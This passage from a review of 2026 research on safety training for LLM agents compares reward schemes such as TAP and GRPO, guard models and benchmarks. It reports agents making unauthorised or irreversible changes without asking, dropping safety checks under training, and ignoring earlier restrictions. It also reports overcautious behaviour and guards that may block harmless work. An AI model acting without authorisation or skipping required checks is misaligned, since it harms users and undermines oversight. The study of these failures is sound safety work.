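| CAPE-Bench, OLMo-3-7B | 34.4, 66.3 | 37.6, 71.1 | 86.1, 84.6 | 27.9, 74.6 |
| CAPE-Bench, Gemma-3-4B | 50.6, 85.0 | 51.4, 83.1 | 98.6, 98.7 | 25.4, 96.1 |

Agents trained with TAP caused less harm than the untrained model or agents trained with GRPO in every row, and in most rows they completed nearly as many tasks as the GRPO agents. In a smaller test on τ-bench, where customers sometimes changed their minds, TAP cut harm from 51% to 3%, while GRPO raised it to 55%.

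On SafeTask, the agents trained with TAP still did damage in 57% to 82% of hazardous episodes. OLMo did slightly less harm with the cautious prompt than with TAP, but it also completed fewer tasks. Every TAP result comes from a single training run, except Qwen's on SafeTask, which is an average of three.

Several differences between the benchmarks may explain why TAP did better on CAPE-Bench. When training on CAPE-Bench, Dong and colleagues raised the hazard rate to 40%, so that nearly every group included a hazard, and adjusted the weights to compensate. On SafeTask, they kept the natural rate. In a group without harm, the attempt that checks ranks worst, so TAP also discourages checking. In the invented group of ten, that attempt would receive 99% of the weight. Dong and colleagues also selected CAPE-Bench tasks on which the untrained model already checked at least occasionally. On SafeTask,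 the user told Qwen and Gemma to use as few tool calls as possible.

TAP can also be too cautious. In a test with annual returns on US investments since 1927, GRPO learned to choose stocks, which returned 12.2% on average, while TAP learned to choose one-month Treasury bills, which returned 3.3%. Dong and colleagues describe β as the user's aversion to risk, but someone saving for a distant retirement might well prefer stocks. Because TAP rescales the rewards, it also cannot distinguish a group whose worst attempt loses a few cents from one whose worst attempt loses a fortune.

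### Visible violations and hidden hazards

Penalties worked in Li and Shi's tests, where the violation was visible in the action, and largely failed in Dong and colleagues' tests, where the danger was hidden and rare. But the two studies also set up their rewards differently. Li and Shi rewarded the correct action, applied the penalty to the wrong one and rescaled the rule signal separately. Dong and colleagues subtracted reward for checking and used one score for the whole attempt.

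A designer could penalize the agent whenever it skips a check, whether or not a hazard is present. This replaces a hidden hazard with a violation that a program can detect, such as deleting a table without first looking for anything that depends on it. Li and Shi's simpler tasks included such a rule, and the agents learned it. However, the designer has to know which check reveals the danger, and the agent has to make that check every time. SafeTask supplies a suitable tool in every task, but a real system may not have one.

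In both studies, the agent receives the signal about harm within the episode. Li and Shi's program penalizes an action as soon as the agent takes it, and the SafeTask simulator includes any damage in the score for the attempt. After the agent deletes the pricing tables, a nightly job that uses them would begin to fail, probably long after the agent had closed the ticket, but the simulator counts the damage immediately. So neither study tests long-delayed harms or penalties. Dong and colleagues leave hazards that unfold over many steps to future work.

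### When should an agent step back?

Without safety training, agents tend to act too soon. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) tested 19 open-weight models, and all typically acted at the first opportunity instead of gathering information. Safety training made agents much safer, and 84% of the improvement remained after later training for helpfulness. In experiments by Dong and colleagues, GRPO removed checks, but the reward there favoured skipping them.

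More capable models also act when they should ask. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 201 office tasks. In the ambiguous tasks, such as a request to forward an email when two emails fit the description, the models made a change without asking 38.8% of the time, despite instructions to ask. The rate ranged from 20% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 62% for DeepSeek V3.2.

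Across all the tasks, 15.2% of runs included a change that the user had not authorised, as did 12.8% of the runs that met the benchmark's conditions for success. Rewarding success alone would therefore have reinforced some unauthorised changes. The test counts these changes but does not measure how much damage they do.

Agents can also skip a check after something has visibly gone wrong. In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, Lia and Dipta (2026) made software return an error that did not reveal whether an action, such as a payment, had gone through. An agent that retries without checking may pay twice. This error made the weaker of the 16 models fail 34% of the tasks they had otherwise passed. Stronger models had more trouble with instructions from people other than the user.

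Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Doubt*, tried to learn from experience when an agent should step back. At 1,036 points in simulated tasks, they copied the environment and made the agent try each available option for one turn. It could ask the user, search for information, make a reversible change or make an irreversible one. The agent then continued on its own. Each of the 3,115 resulting outcomes received the score

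task success − λ × interaction cost − η × critical errors

where λ and η are weights and a critical error is an irreversible action without the required authorisation. A separate controller learned to predict the three parts of the score and could override the agent's choice.

The controller raised the agents' scores on unfamiliar kinds of task by 0.02 to 0.06 on the benchmark's scale, but for two of the three models the uncertainty range included zero. Critical errors became more common in every evaluation of the final system for which Liu and colleagues report them, so they say their result is about competence, not safety.

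The scoring formula may be part of the reason. With λ and η both at 1, as in one of the main comparisons, an unauthorised irreversible action lowers the score no more than failing the task does. Critical errors occurred in only 3% to 5% of the trials, so they had little effect on the average. Starting with a question to the user gave little protection, since 4.3% of those trials still ended in a critical error.

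A controller that stayed active for the whole task overrode 93% of the agents' decisions and lowered the benchmark score by 0.07. When it returned control to them after proposing the same kind of action three times in a row, it overrode 23% of decisions and raised the score by 0.03. In a separate comparison on recorded decision points, always asking the user did much worse than always searching.

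The training data were also noisy. Liu and colleagues ran each option only once, and when they repeated the process, the best option changed at 345 of 725 decision points. More repetitions would give a better estimate of each option's average result, but that average might still look good for an option that occasionally leads to disaster.

### Harm that appears later in the task

Several 2026 tests include longer delays, but they examine untrained agents or separate guards and do not penalize the agent during training. *ATBench* (2026), a collection of agent records for testing safety judgements, contains a case in which an agent creates a group identifier while setting up a support system. Much later, the agent receives a request for a large removal using that identifier and carries it out without asking for confirmation. Creating the identifier was harmless by itself, so penalizing that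 step would have required predicting the later request.

Delay can also make agents less likely to follow an instruction. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) tested whether agents still respected an earlier safety restriction when they resumed a task. Across 412 matched cases and seven models, the failure rate reached 11.5% on GPT-5.5. Restoring the restriction and checking every action before execution eliminated the failures observed on that model, but this does not protect against harms that no rule mentions.

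In *JANUS*, Xiong, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained a guard, Vanguard, to forecast harm. In their example, an agent has set up graphics software that depends on a particular driver and later plans to update that driver for another task, which would break the earlier setup. Vanguard reads the record so far, writes a summary of what will probably happen next, and then decides whether to block the action. Training rewarded summaries that matched what actually happened next and led to correct decisions.

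The forecast resembles the rollout that Lindner and colleagues suggested, in which the agent continues its task. Xiong and colleagues tested the guard on *LPS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long computer tasks with ordinary and malicious requests.

| Guard | Unsafe outcomes on LPS-Bench |
|---|---|
| None | 84.2% |
| Best of the six other defences | 32.3% |
| Vanguard without the forecasting component | 21.1% |
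| Vanguard without a forecast when in use | 16.3% |
| Vanguard | 7.5% |
| Vanguard given the true continuation | 5.3% |

Forecasting cut unsafe outcomes by almost two thirds compared with the version without it, and the forecasts were nearly as useful as the true continuation. But a guard that blocked too many harmless actions would also do well on this measure. Xiong and colleagues measured the completion of harmless tasks only on another benchmark, AgentDojo, where Vanguard did not reduce it. The guard's training data came from simulated tools, and GPT-5.5 wrote the labels and summaries.

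Such a forecast, like Liang and colleagues' simulated outcomes, could supply a timely penalty during training, even for harms that no fixed rule describes. However, the forecasting model would then be a learned judge, and Li and Shi's agents learned nothing useful from a judge with about 6% false alarms.
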